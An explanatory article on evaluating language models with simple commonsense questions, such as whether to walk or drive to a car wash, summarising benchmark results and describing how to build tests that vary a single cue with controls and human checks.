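Fresh variants are more informative than the famous question. CORE-100 has 16 questions in which something has to be present, and Li and colleagues collected models' answers in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. One question asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the ten models chose driving in 46% of tries on average. Stronger successors to several of these models have since come out.

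*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, provides the strongest recent evidence on easy questions in general. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants and were chosen partly because a failure would be surprising. The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but got every variant right on every try in 80.5% to 92.4% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

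Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers were failures to perceive something in a picture, so mistakes on simple text questions are becoming rare among the best models. But these totals can't show whether a short distance or a low price still influences the answers, which would require a test that changes only that cue.

### Building a test around one cue

A benchmark builder can start by reading models' explanations of their wrong answers. In about 70% of the wrong answers in Jo's first study, Claude had treated the question as one about distance. An explanation may not reveal the real cause, so the builder should test whether the focus on distance caused the errors.

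For the car wash, five questions are enough to catch the most likely shortcuts. The last three columns of the table show how three simple solvers would perform.

| Trip | Right answer | Goes by distance | Always drives | Drives if the question mentions a car wash, otherwise goes by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 50 m | Walk | right | wrong | right |
| Coffee, 5 km | Drive | right | right | right |
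| Washing the car, 50 m | Drive | wrong | right | right |
| Washing the car, 5 km | Drive | right | right | right |
| Gift card from the car wash, 50 m | Walk | right | wrong | wrong |

Each solver gets three or four of the five questions right, so an average score would make all of them look fairly competent. The builder should therefore give credit only when a solver gets all five right, or report the result for each question separately.

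The builder should change only the cue. If that makes the question longer, the builder also needs a version with an irrelevant addition of the same length. In one version of a CORE-100 question about moving a couch, Li and colleagues added that the couch was far too heavy to carry. In another, they added that it had a light grey fabric cover. Across the benchmark, irrelevant additions changed each model's accuracy by at most about 2 points. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher when the question stated the hidden condition than when it included an irrelevant addition, so the gain came from the information rather than the extra length.

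Before testing models, the builder should have people answer every version. Changing the cue should change their answers to the control but not to the main question. This check would have revealed the problem with the petrol station that might repair tyres. It would also catch questions that leave out the goal. Opper's *The car wash is 5 minutes away, on foot* asks whether to walk or take the car but never mentions washing it, which makes the question unclear. GPT-5.4 sensibly chose walking and added that the main reason to take the car would be to have it washed.

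The probabilities that Li and colleagues used are unavailable for many proprietary models. The builder can instead ask each question many times, in several wordings, and plot the share of "drive" answers at each distance. With 20 tries per distance, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and with 100 tries by about 10. That is precise enough to show whether the answers still depend on distance when they shouldn't, though it would miss a small effect.
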